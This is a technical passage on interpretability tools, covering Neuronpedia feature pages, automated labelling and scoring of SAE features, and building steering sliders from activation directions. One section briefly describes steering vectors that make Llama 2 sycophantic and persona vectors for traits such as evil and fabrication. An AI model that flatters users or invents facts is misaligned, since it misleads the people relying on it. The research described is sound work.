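| Top-activating texts | Runs the model on a fixed collection of passages and keeps those where the feature is strongest, with the active tokens highlighted |
| Activation histogram and density | Counts how often the feature reaches each strength, and on what share of tokens it is active at all |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | Multiplies the feature's direction by the model's final scoring matrix |
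| Similar features | Compares directions, using the overlap calculation from the age-and-glasses example |
| Label | Has another language model read some of the activating texts and write a phrase |
| Score | Has a language model predict from the label where the feature is active |

One Neuronpedia page describes feature 26187 of Pythia-70M, a very small model, as "references to steering mechanisms". Neuronpedia ran the model on 32,768 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.2 million tokens, and lists the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.375 percent. If that figure comes from the same passages, the feature was active on about 15,700 tokens. Someone who reads the top 20 examples would then have seen about one in 800 of the tokens that activate it.

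The parts of a page do not always agree. This feature's promoted tokens are stray symbols and fragments such as "ably" and "hee", which have nothing to do with steering, and its label has no score. The label may still be right, because this feature is in the first layer, where promoted tokens reveal little. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, points out that the promoted-token calculation is equivalent to the logit lens, so it skips every layer between the feature and the output.

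Elsewhere the promoted tokens are more useful. For a feature labelled "references to documentation and user guides", Neuronpedia lists "documentation", "docs" and "doc" at the top. For a feature of another model, labelled "documentation links and related topics", Neuronpedia lists "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and puts "documentation" among the tokens that the feature makes less likely. Someone who chose that feature by its label, hoping for more mentions of documentation, might get fewer. (A later section takes up how well labels predict the effects of steering.)

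### How a model writes a label and how another scores it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues started automatic labelling at OpenAI with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages with a neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short explanation, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" (The Decoder, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*). GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text, a step called simulation. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

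Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. If the label leads GPT-4 to guess 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. If it leads GPT-4 to guess 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the correlation is zero, even though the neuron was slightly active on the last token.

OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but most of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about 0.3 percent, scored 0.8 or more, and most of the neurons with these labels were "not very interesting". GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and no others, and found high error rates even for the most confident labels.

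As expected, SAE features are easier to label than polysemantic neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons. A Llama model wrote each feature's label from 40 short passages that activated it, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. Scoring the labels cost much more, so they designed cheaper tests than simulation.

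In detection, a model reads the label and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label. With the same Llama model as scorer, scoring 100,000 features cost about $590 with detection and $680 with fuzzing, against $3,600 to $18,700 with simulation. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

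Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might respond to the word "bank" only in passages about rivers but be labeled "the word bank". The label would do well on fuzzing, because the marked token is always "bank". It would do worse on detection, because the scorer would also accept passages about mortgages that contain the word.

The label also depends on which examples the labelling model reads. When Paulo and colleagues used only the examples with the strongest activations, they got concise labels that failed on weaker ones. Examples from the whole range gave labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both kinds, with up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. Two models from different companies write the labels, and each tests the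 other's. The test also includes passages that activate a similar feature but not this one, which should expose labels that are too broad. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scorer predicts which band of activation strength each document came from, so the test covers how strongly the feature activates as well as whether it does.

A high score can still be weak evidence that a label is accurate. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random GPT-2 features. The software had centered most of the activating passages on the token where the feature was most active. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages, was 0.979, compared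 with 0.838 for the language models that had read the label.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code. When he assumed that the marks on non-activating passages fell at random, the rule's accuracy dropped to 0.880, and its lead was no longer statistically significant. But a rule that only counted the marks, and so did not depend on where they fell, reached 0.969. The language models do not seem to have exploited the trick, though very few of the stored passages could show whether they had. Labels do carry information. On passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. Scores are good enough for discarding the worst labels, but reading the examples is a better way to choose between two features that score 0.80 and 0.85.

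*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids labels. In its intruder test, a judge sees several passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and tries to pick out the odd one.

### From Microscope to Neuronpedia

OpenAI opened Microscope, one of the first such browsers, in 2020. It had pages for the neurons of eight image networks, with the icons that feature visualisation produces. In 2023 Bills and colleagues released a neuron viewer for GPT-2 alongside their labels.

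Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia that summer from OpenAI's data and code. It became a game in which players wrote labels (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). They submitted more than 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's, but the players could not keep pace with dictionaries of millions of features. Lin closed the game in early 2024 and rebuilt the site for researchers. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site's feature pages follow a layout from Anthropic, which Callum McDougall had reproduced in a program called SAE Vis. On 31 March 2025 Lin published the site's code and more than four terabytes of data, so a company can now run a private copy with its own model.

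By 2026 the site also offered steering and circuit graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to one predicted token. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) used the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a small Gemma model completes with "Austin". When he suppressed the group of features for Texas, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. When he added a feature for California, it answered "Sacramento". He calls such results strong evidence for the diagram but not proof. Prompts were then limited to 64 tokens, so the graphs suited single sentences better than longer texts. The site has since added tools that describe a whole activation in plain English.

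Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, tried to improve neuron labels by generating many candidates for each neuron and ranking them by how well a simulator could use them to predict activations on new text. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best labels, and that model wrote better labels than GPT-4o-mini. Transluce's Monitor interface starts from a conversation instead of a search box, which suits someone who has noticed a strange reply but has no concept to search for. The user chats with a Llama model, sees which labelled neurons were active in the reply, and can strengthen or weaken them. In Transluce's demonstration, the model claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and the active neurons included some for dates and Bible verses. Weakening those neurons led the model to the right answer.

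### One search, from an idea to candidates

Suppose a designer wants to control how much a text is about finding things, and has chosen Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page lists four releases for this model, each from a different research group, and a release can contain many dictionaries for different layers and in different sizes. The designer can search the labels across all of them or pick one first.

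Neuronpedia has two main kinds of search. One finds features whose labels are close in meaning to the query. The other runs a sentence, such as "She finally found her keys", through the model and lists the features that respond most strongly. This method does not depend on labels, but it returns features for everything in the sentence, including its grammar and its female subject. Users can narrow these results to a chosen token or layer.

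Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries contain at least two candidates. Neuronpedia labels feature 16179 in layer 2 as "occurrences of the word 'find' in various contexts" and feature 15294 in layer 9 as search and discovery phrases, with an emphasis on locating suitable options. The layer 9 feature sounds closer to what the designer wants.

The designer can check by typing test sentences into each page. "He tracked down the leak" expresses the idea of finding something without using the word "find", while "The jury will find for the plaintiff" uses the word in a different sense. If the layer 9 feature activates on the first sentence but not the second, it is worth trying as a control. If it activates only on the second, its label is wrong for this purpose, whatever its score.

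It is better to record a feature's number and dictionary than its label, because labels change. For one feature of a larger Gemma model, Neuronpedia shows both "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and, from a newer method, "dashboard". Neuronpedia announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* that it had rewritten many of its Gemma Scope labels, so the same search could give different results the following week.

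### Near-duplicates, split concepts and gaps

A concept can have several candidate features partly because of feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their larger dictionary had three, one of which responded mostly to the letters and another mostly to the digits. Neither dictionary is wrong, but steering with only one of the three features would miss part of the concept.

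A general feature can also miss some of the cases it seems to cover. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for dogs. Because training pushes the SAE to keep few features active, it may learn to use only the dog feature for dogs, so the animal feature doesn't activate on them. Researchers call this absorption. The top examples for the animal feature would still look right, because it is hard to notice that dogs are missing from a list of cats and horses.

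The evidence is mixed on whether larger dictionaries are harder to label. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cites earlier work in which features became less interpretable as dictionaries grew, because the finer features were harder to describe. Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for SAEs with more features. These findings may not conflict much, since a model can easily label a feature that is too narrow for a person to use.

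Some concepts have no feature. Google PAIR, a design research group, made a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features that people can search for a concept. A large share of these features concern programming, so a designer may find several for code comments but none for a particular kind of grief. *Decoding Dark Matter* trains smaller dictionaries of features on text from one field, such as physics papers, to pick up its rare concepts.

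A feature can also be in the dictionary but have no usable page. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a Gemma model with a dictionary of 131,000 features. On average, 15 percent of the features in a layer never activated, and 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. Many of these features activated more often on longer passages or on text closer to the SAE's training data.

Some features are easier to understand from their effects than from the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model write words about reputation but activates on inputs with no simple pattern. Someone who searches by sentence or by an input-based label would probably miss it.

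### Asking for a concept in ConceptViz

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for choosing a layer and then a feature. It covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features each (about 426,000 in total), and takes its labels and examples from Neuronpedia. The user types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording. The tool compares the query with every label and ranks the layers three times, by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest features each contains. It then averages the three ranks, so a layer that comes first, second and sixth gets a score of 3.

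The user picks a layer and browses a map on which features with similar labels are close together. For each feature, a chart plots example passages by how strongly they activate it and how closely they match its label. Passages that activate the feature strongly but match its label poorly, or the reverse, stand out.

In one scenario, a domain expert searched for plants and chose feature 983 in layer 4, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The chart showed that a passage about a factory activated the feature strongly, though it hardly matched the label. The feature evidently responded to the word "plant" as well as to vegetation. The expert then raised the feature on a sentence about a beautiful garden, and the model produced more text about plants. Li and colleagues count this as support for the botanical meaning, but the test was weak because a garden prompt was unlikely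 to bring out the factory meaning.

In the other scenario, a concept was split across several features. A search for superheroes led to feature 6610, which responded to superhero names. The tool then found three more features that responded to the same names. One of them, 9638, responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that 6610 represents heroes in general and 9638 only characters from entertainment franchises. A handful of names is weak evidence for that, but someone who had stopped at the best match would not have known about the other features.

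Twelve computer science students, all with some knowledge of SAEs, tested ConceptViz. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their own. Their average ratings on ten statements ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, which shows that they liked the tool. The study had no comparison tool, so it doesn't show whether ConceptViz works better than Neuronpedia's own search. Li and colleagues also don't report how many students found a suitable feature, which would be more informative than the ratings. Because ConceptViz searches labels, it will miss a good feature with a bad label.

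### Who uses the browsers and what they cover

Most users are probably researchers, since Lin says the site is meant to speed up interpretability research. ConceptViz's study participants had a similar background, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that novices might struggle in ways the study did not reveal. There is little sign of writers or office workers using these sites, although a product designer could use one to pick features for them.

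Neuronpedia lists open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so the strongest commercial models are missing. The share of layers covered also varies by model. Gemma 2 2B has a dictionary for every layer, but Neuronpedia added only three of 46 layers for Gemma 2 27B and began with one of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. Features that exist only in the other layers have no page. Even a complete set of dictionaries would leave out whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

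### What the strongest examples hide

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) how misleading top examples can be. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each of several neurons.

On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what songs mean. On a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one collection would have had a convincing label for the neuron. Across the four collections, the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

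The researchers also had annotators judge sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random sentences. Two annotators looked at each set, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. But both also found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets for random directions in activation space, which would not be expected to represent anything. A coherent page of examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents something in the model.

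Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of activation space, so the neighbours at the extreme differ from one collection to another. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others, which added to the problem. The researchers did find some directions whose meaning held across all four collections.

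The illusion may be weaker for SAE features, because training makes each feature inactive on most text, whereas a random direction produces some value for every sentence. But Paulo and colleagues' narrow labels show a milder form of the same problem. Neuronpedia's developers let users test features on new text because, as they wrote in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the strongest examples can mislead. Someone building a slider for legal letters should run a few dozen real ones through the feature before trusting a label based on general web text.

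## Turning an activation direction into a slider

A designer can get a direction from a feature browser, or produce one in minutes by comparing sets of examples, which doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. To turn the direction into a slider, the designer still has to choose which layer and which tokens to change, and how strongly to change them at each slider position.

### Where the direction comes from

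The quickest method, Activation Addition, needs two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Like the font tool's boldness direction, the resulting direction includes accidental differences between the examples, and a single pair gives no way to average them out.

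*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. The contrast vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters. Llama 2 called eating only dessert "a great idea" with a vector for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) added, and declined to recommend the diet with the vector subtracted. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. But someone has to supply the questions, and many qualities that matter to a writer are hard to turn into a choice between two answers.

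Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies the same subtraction to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the software needs only a written description of a trait to produce the two groups of examples, and a negative strength suppresses the trait. Anthropic made vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. The Decoder reports that it tested the method on small open models from Alibaba and Meta. The method would suit a product team that wants a "patient" slider but has no examples of patience. It probably fails for traits the model can't display on request, since there would be nothing to compare.

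A developer who has used a probe to build a gauge for formality may want to steer with the probe's weights, which are also a direction. But a probe learns whatever best separates the examples. Suppose formality adds (1, 0) to an activation, while sentence length adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The best detector is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the effect of length. Steering along (1, −1) would lower the second number, which formality never changes. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives a similar reason for steering with an SAE's decoder instead of its encoder.

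Once someone has trained a dictionary for the layer, the decoder's direction can be used as is, but the dictionary may have no feature for the concept, or only several partial ones. DimSteer uses the main axes of variation among sampled replies as its directions, so it needs neither examples nor a dictionary. However, it won't produce a formality slider if all the replies are equally formal.

### The layer, the tokens and the kind of change

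Researchers usually choose a layer by trying all of them. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at every layer and measured how much the answers to 50 new questions changed. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers. Activations for answers that showed a behaviour began to separate from those for answers that didn't about a third of the way through the model, and for refusals they separated abruptly at layer 10. Before the activations separate, the model has not yet computed the distinction, and near the end few layers remain to act on it. The best layer depends on the concept and the model. Turner and colleagues' vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, where over 90 percent of the steered texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without steering.

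Activation Addition changes the activations at only a few tokens, usually at the start of the prompt. Contrastive Activation Addition changes them at every token after the user's prompt, so it affects only the reply. That seems the safer default for a writing tool, because the model processes the facts in the request normally.

The designer also has to choose between adding to a feature, clamping it and removing it. As *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) explains, clamping overwrites the feature's strength with a target value:

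new activation = old activation + (target − current strength) × direction

Suppose a feature has strengths of 0, 2 and 9 at three tokens. Adding 5 gives 5, 7 and 14, while clamping at 5 gives 5, 5 and 5. Clamping at 0 removes the feature. Subtracting 5 gives −5, −3 and 4, which leaves some of the feature at the last token and makes the other two strengths negative, which they never are in the SAE's own output. A slider that adds is easier to understand because setting it to 0 leaves the model unchanged. Setting a clamping slider to 0 removes the feature, so it needs a separate "off" position.

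### From slider position to strength

Activation vectors are longer in some layers than in others, so a steering strength of 8 may be large at one layer and negligible at another. A slider is easier to interpret if it sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A slider at 0.5 along the direction (1, 0) adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the first number and gives (5.5, 4).

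A second slider along (0.6, 0.8), also set to 0.5, adds 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2), which gives (7, 6). The first number has now risen by 4 in total, although its own slider added only 2.5. The second slider's reading has also risen by 4, because the two directions overlap. If the sliders controlled warmth and informality, a user who moved both would get a letter that was warmer and more casual than the settings indicate.

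The program can correct for the overlap by solving for pushes that raise each reading by exactly the requested amount. Here both pushes shrink to about 1.56, and the activation becomes (5.5, 5.25). But if the user moves only the first slider, the total push must grow from 2.5 to 3.125, as with the repaired age slider for faces. The correction applies only at this layer, and later layers may mix the two qualities again.

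### The Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower

The best-known example of steering by clamping is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic opened to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. Researchers had clamped an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value, and the model answered as if it were the bridge or kept bringing the bridge into its replies. Anthropic said the feature came from a middle layer and that it used clamping values of 5 to 10 times a feature's highest recorded activation.

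Developers later tried to reproduce this with the Eiffel Tower on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. They chose a feature in layer 15 whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. By Anthropic's rule, the strength should have been about 24 to 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced nonsense. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's recorded maximum. They couldn't explain the gap, but a feature's maximum may depend on how its dictionary was trained, in which case the same multiple would not work across models.

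The best strength also varied from prompt to prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it repeated itself. When the user asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model mentioned the Eiffel Tower.

In a sweep over 50 prompts, weak steering had no visible effect. Over a narrow range of stronger settings, mentions of the tower rose while fluency fell abruptly. Beyond that range, the model wrote "E E E E E" and stopped mentioning the tower. On 400 more prompts at the best setting, a language model judge gave average scores, out of 2, of 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency.

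Clamping led to more mentions of the Eiffel Tower than adding did, and the text was no less fluent. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite with Gemma models, so a developer should test both. A lower temperature and a mild repetition penalty made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers was hardly better than steering one, perhaps because the features were redundant.

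### Why strong steering breaks the text

A strong push makes different tokens harder for the model to distinguish. Consider two tokens with activations (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles. A slider at 5 adds 25 along (1, 0) to both and gives (28, 4) and (29, −3), which are only about 14 degrees apart. Most language models rescale activations before each layer, so the extra length doesn't help, and the difference between the tokens shrinks to a small fraction of the whole. Later layers also rarely received activations like these in training.

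Each time a steered model writes "Eiffel", the word becomes part of its input and can activate the feature further. Adding the steering vector then applies the same push to an activation that is already high. Clamping holds the feature at one level, which may be why it worked better in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much ability Gemma 2 2B loses under four steering methods, using multiple-choice knowledge tests. With all four methods, scores stayed close to the unsteered model's below a strength of about 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and approached zero at higher strengths.

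### Setting the ends of the slider

One way to set the slider's maximum is to measure how much steering disturbs the model's predictions. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, raised each vector's strength until the model's cross-entropy loss was 0.5 higher than without steering. This loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the token that actually comes next. With a 0.5 increase, the model typically gives the correct token about 61 percent of its former probability, since e^−0.5 is about 0.61. They needed this rule because a small strength has a large effect in some directions and little effect in others.

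A loss threshold gives a sensible first maximum for the slider, but the Eiffel Tower prompts show that it won't suit every request. The designer should then try several strengths on a few dozen real inputs and lower the maximum if many of the replies become incoherent. If nothing changes until the strength reaches 6, the slider's first step should be near 6, or users will drag it a third of the way and conclude that it does nothing.

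The program can also check each reply. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the share of repeated three-word sequences was a warning sign that was easy to compute, and values above 0.2 in short answers usually indicated a problem. An interface could discard such a reply and try again with a weaker push, though it should tell the user.

### Choosing a vector by what it does

Chalnev and colleagues measured each direction's effect rather than inferring it from the direction's origin. For every feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma 2 2B, they generated 896 short texts while adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. They then ran the texts back through the model and used the SAE to see which features were more active than in unsteered text.

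Some effects were surprising. One feature was active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. It turned out to respond only to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and a year often comes next. (The next section covers Anthropic's study of 29 features, which tests whether labels predict effects.)

Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering or SAE-TS, looks for a vector with the wanted effect and few others. They collected 50,000 vectors with their measured effects and fitted a linear rule:

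predicted effects = x·M + b

Here x is the steering vector, M is a learned matrix with one column per feature, and b is the effect that almost any steering vector has. The steering vector for raising one feature is that feature's column of M, the direction that raises it most, minus a direction that represents the common side effects in b.

Chalnev and colleagues steered the model towards nine topics as it continued the words "I think". A language model rated each text from 0 to 1 for topic and for coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings. At each method's best strength, SAE-TS came first on seven topics and averaged 0.37, compared with 0.12 for contrast vectors and 0.13 for single features. For London, it scored 0.58 and the others scored less than 0.01. At very high strengths, though, its London texts were all about fashion shows and art exhibitions.

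SAE-TS still needs a person to pick the target feature. Feature Guided Activation Additions, or FGAA, which Soo and colleagues introduced, picks a set of features from examples. It averages each feature's strength over wanted and unwanted texts and subtracts. It then drops features that are active on more than 1 percent of tokens, along with those that respond mainly to the start of a text. It keeps the features with the largest differences and uses Chalnev's linear rule to find a vector that produces that pattern. Soo and colleagues reported these average scores for the same nine topics:

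| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Contrast vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

FGAA scored highest on eight topics with the smaller model but only four with the larger one, where plain contrast vectors scored highest on three. Soo and colleagues had also tuned the number of features that FGAA keeps. Measuring effects clearly helps, but a score of 0.47 could mean about 0.69 for topic and 0.69 for coherence. The tests used models without instruction training and texts of about 33 tokens, so they don't show that the method can make a letter warmer without damaging it. The linear rule also has to be fitted separately for each layer, and when Soo and colleagues wrote, only layer 12 of each model had a public rule.

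### Inputs that respond backwards

A slider can work on average and still fail for many users. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrast vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they measured how the gap between the two answers' logits changed as the strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5. For several behaviours, nearly half the questions moved in the wrong direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same for about a third of all questions across 36 behaviours, with a range from 3 to 50 percent. (A shift in the logits doesn't always change the answer, so fewer replies than this would actually flip.)

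A steering vector averaged from examples that disagree can reduce the intended behaviour on some inputs. If three pairs of examples differ by (3, 1), (2, −2) and (−2, 1), their average is (1, 0). For inputs like the third pair, the behaviour lies in the opposite direction along the first axis, so adding (1, 0) reduces it. Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the wanted and unwanted examples separated cleanly along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concludes that one straight line is often too simple to represent a behaviour.

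The vector may also pick up something other than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues made "A" and "B" the wanted answer equally often, but one vector still worked better when the wanted answer was "B", and another when it was "A". Balancing the examples evidently doesn't remove every such bias, and a slider trained on written letters could have similar biases towards a certain length or greeting that nobody has checked for.

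Changing the prompt weakens steering further. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly still worked, but less well on average. They transferred best between prompts that already led the model to behave similarly. This is a problem for sliders, because people usually use them to get something the model wouldn't normally write.

A designer can partly estimate how well steering will work before building the slider. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared length of the contrast vector by the total spread within the two groups of examples. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked. They tested only multiple-choice questions and didn't check whether vectors with high ratios left the writing fluent.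 A low ratio is a good reason to collect better examples or drop the slider, but a slider with a high ratio still needs testing on real text.

A test of a slider should report how many inputs get worse as well as the average change. If a warmth slider raises the warmth scores of two-thirds of letters by 3 points and lowers the rest by 2, the average gain is 1.3 points, even though the slider works backwards for a third of the letters.

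## Checking that a feature's label predicts what steering it does

A slider can change every text in the same way and still mislead users if its name makes them expect a different change. Designers run this risk whenever they name a slider after the label a feature has in a feature browser. The label describes the texts that activate the feature, whereas the slider's effect depends on what later layers do with the added direction. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) concludes that there is no inherent reason for the activating texts and the steering effect to correspond.

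One reason a feature's label and its steering effect can differ is that language models predict the next token. A feature that responds to the word "primary" may mainly help the model predict the word after it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used such a feature to steer a Gemma 2 model as it continued "She saw a". Weak and medium steering had no clear effect. With strong steering, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary".

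*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. The link makes sense in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". But a slider labelled "business competition" might add words about war to a letter that has nothing to do with business.

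### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad and colleagues call a feature an input feature if it mainly responds to a pattern in the text, and an output feature if it mainly changes what the model writes next. They score every feature on each role, using the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. These tokens are calculated the same way as the promoted tokens on a browser page.

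For the input score, they take 20 to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where it is strongest. The score is the share of those tokens that are among the 20. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while raising the feature sharply, and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next token:

output score = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without steering

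Here r is that token's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose V is 100,000 and steering moves "hair" to first place with a probability of 0.8. Without steering, "hair" has a probability near zero after this prompt, so the score is about 0.8. If steering instead left the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in 5,000th place with a probability of 0.00001, the score would be almost zero.

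The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced text about a girl with "her hair a mess". None of the tokens that activated this feature most strongly were on its list of hair words, so a label based on those tokens might not have mentioned hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. The few features that scored high on both often made the model write a word that accompanies the top token instead of the token itself, such as "lenses" for a feature whose top token was "contact".

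Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. The researchers steered with each feature while the model continued 50 short openings, and counted how many of the 20 promoted tokens appeared in each continuation. Continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens with all the features, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the features that scored at least 0.9. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of the features. Removing the same number at random made no significant difference. But the count uses the same 20 tokens as the output score, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

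AXBENCH provides a fairer test, because a language model rates whether the steered replies include a named concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. These are the averages for features from two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues had published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
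| Only those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when they compare their filtered features with the published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain was 86 percent in layer 20 and 21 percent in layer 31. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed the filter, and a designer would have no slider for those concepts.

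The output score doesn't use the label either. It compares a feature's effect with the tokens it promotes, so a feature can score well and still have the wrong label.

Label scores from a feature browser can't replace a steering test. Paulo and colleagues compared two kinds of label for features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. For labels written from activating texts, they used fuzzing, the test that uses marked tokens. For labels written from steering effects, they measured how much more likely a language model found the label after reading steered text. They compared features at matched steering strengths, because strong enough steering makes almost any effect easy to describe. The two scores had a slight negative correlation, so a designer who picks the feature with the highest fuzzing score may get a slightly worse slider. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*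 (2026) reports a similar problem with choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour. It suggests adding related features that have split from the same concept.

### Dictionaries with better labels

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a designer could avoid the problem by choosing a dictionary whose features are easy to label accurately. They trained 90 SAEs on three small models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could use the labels to predict which texts would activate the features. They also used the AXBENCH ratings to measure how well 100 of the SAE's features steered the model it was trained on.

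They then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs in which the SAE with better labels also steered better, minus the share in which it steered worse. It was 0.298, so the SAE with better labels steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent for the least sparse.

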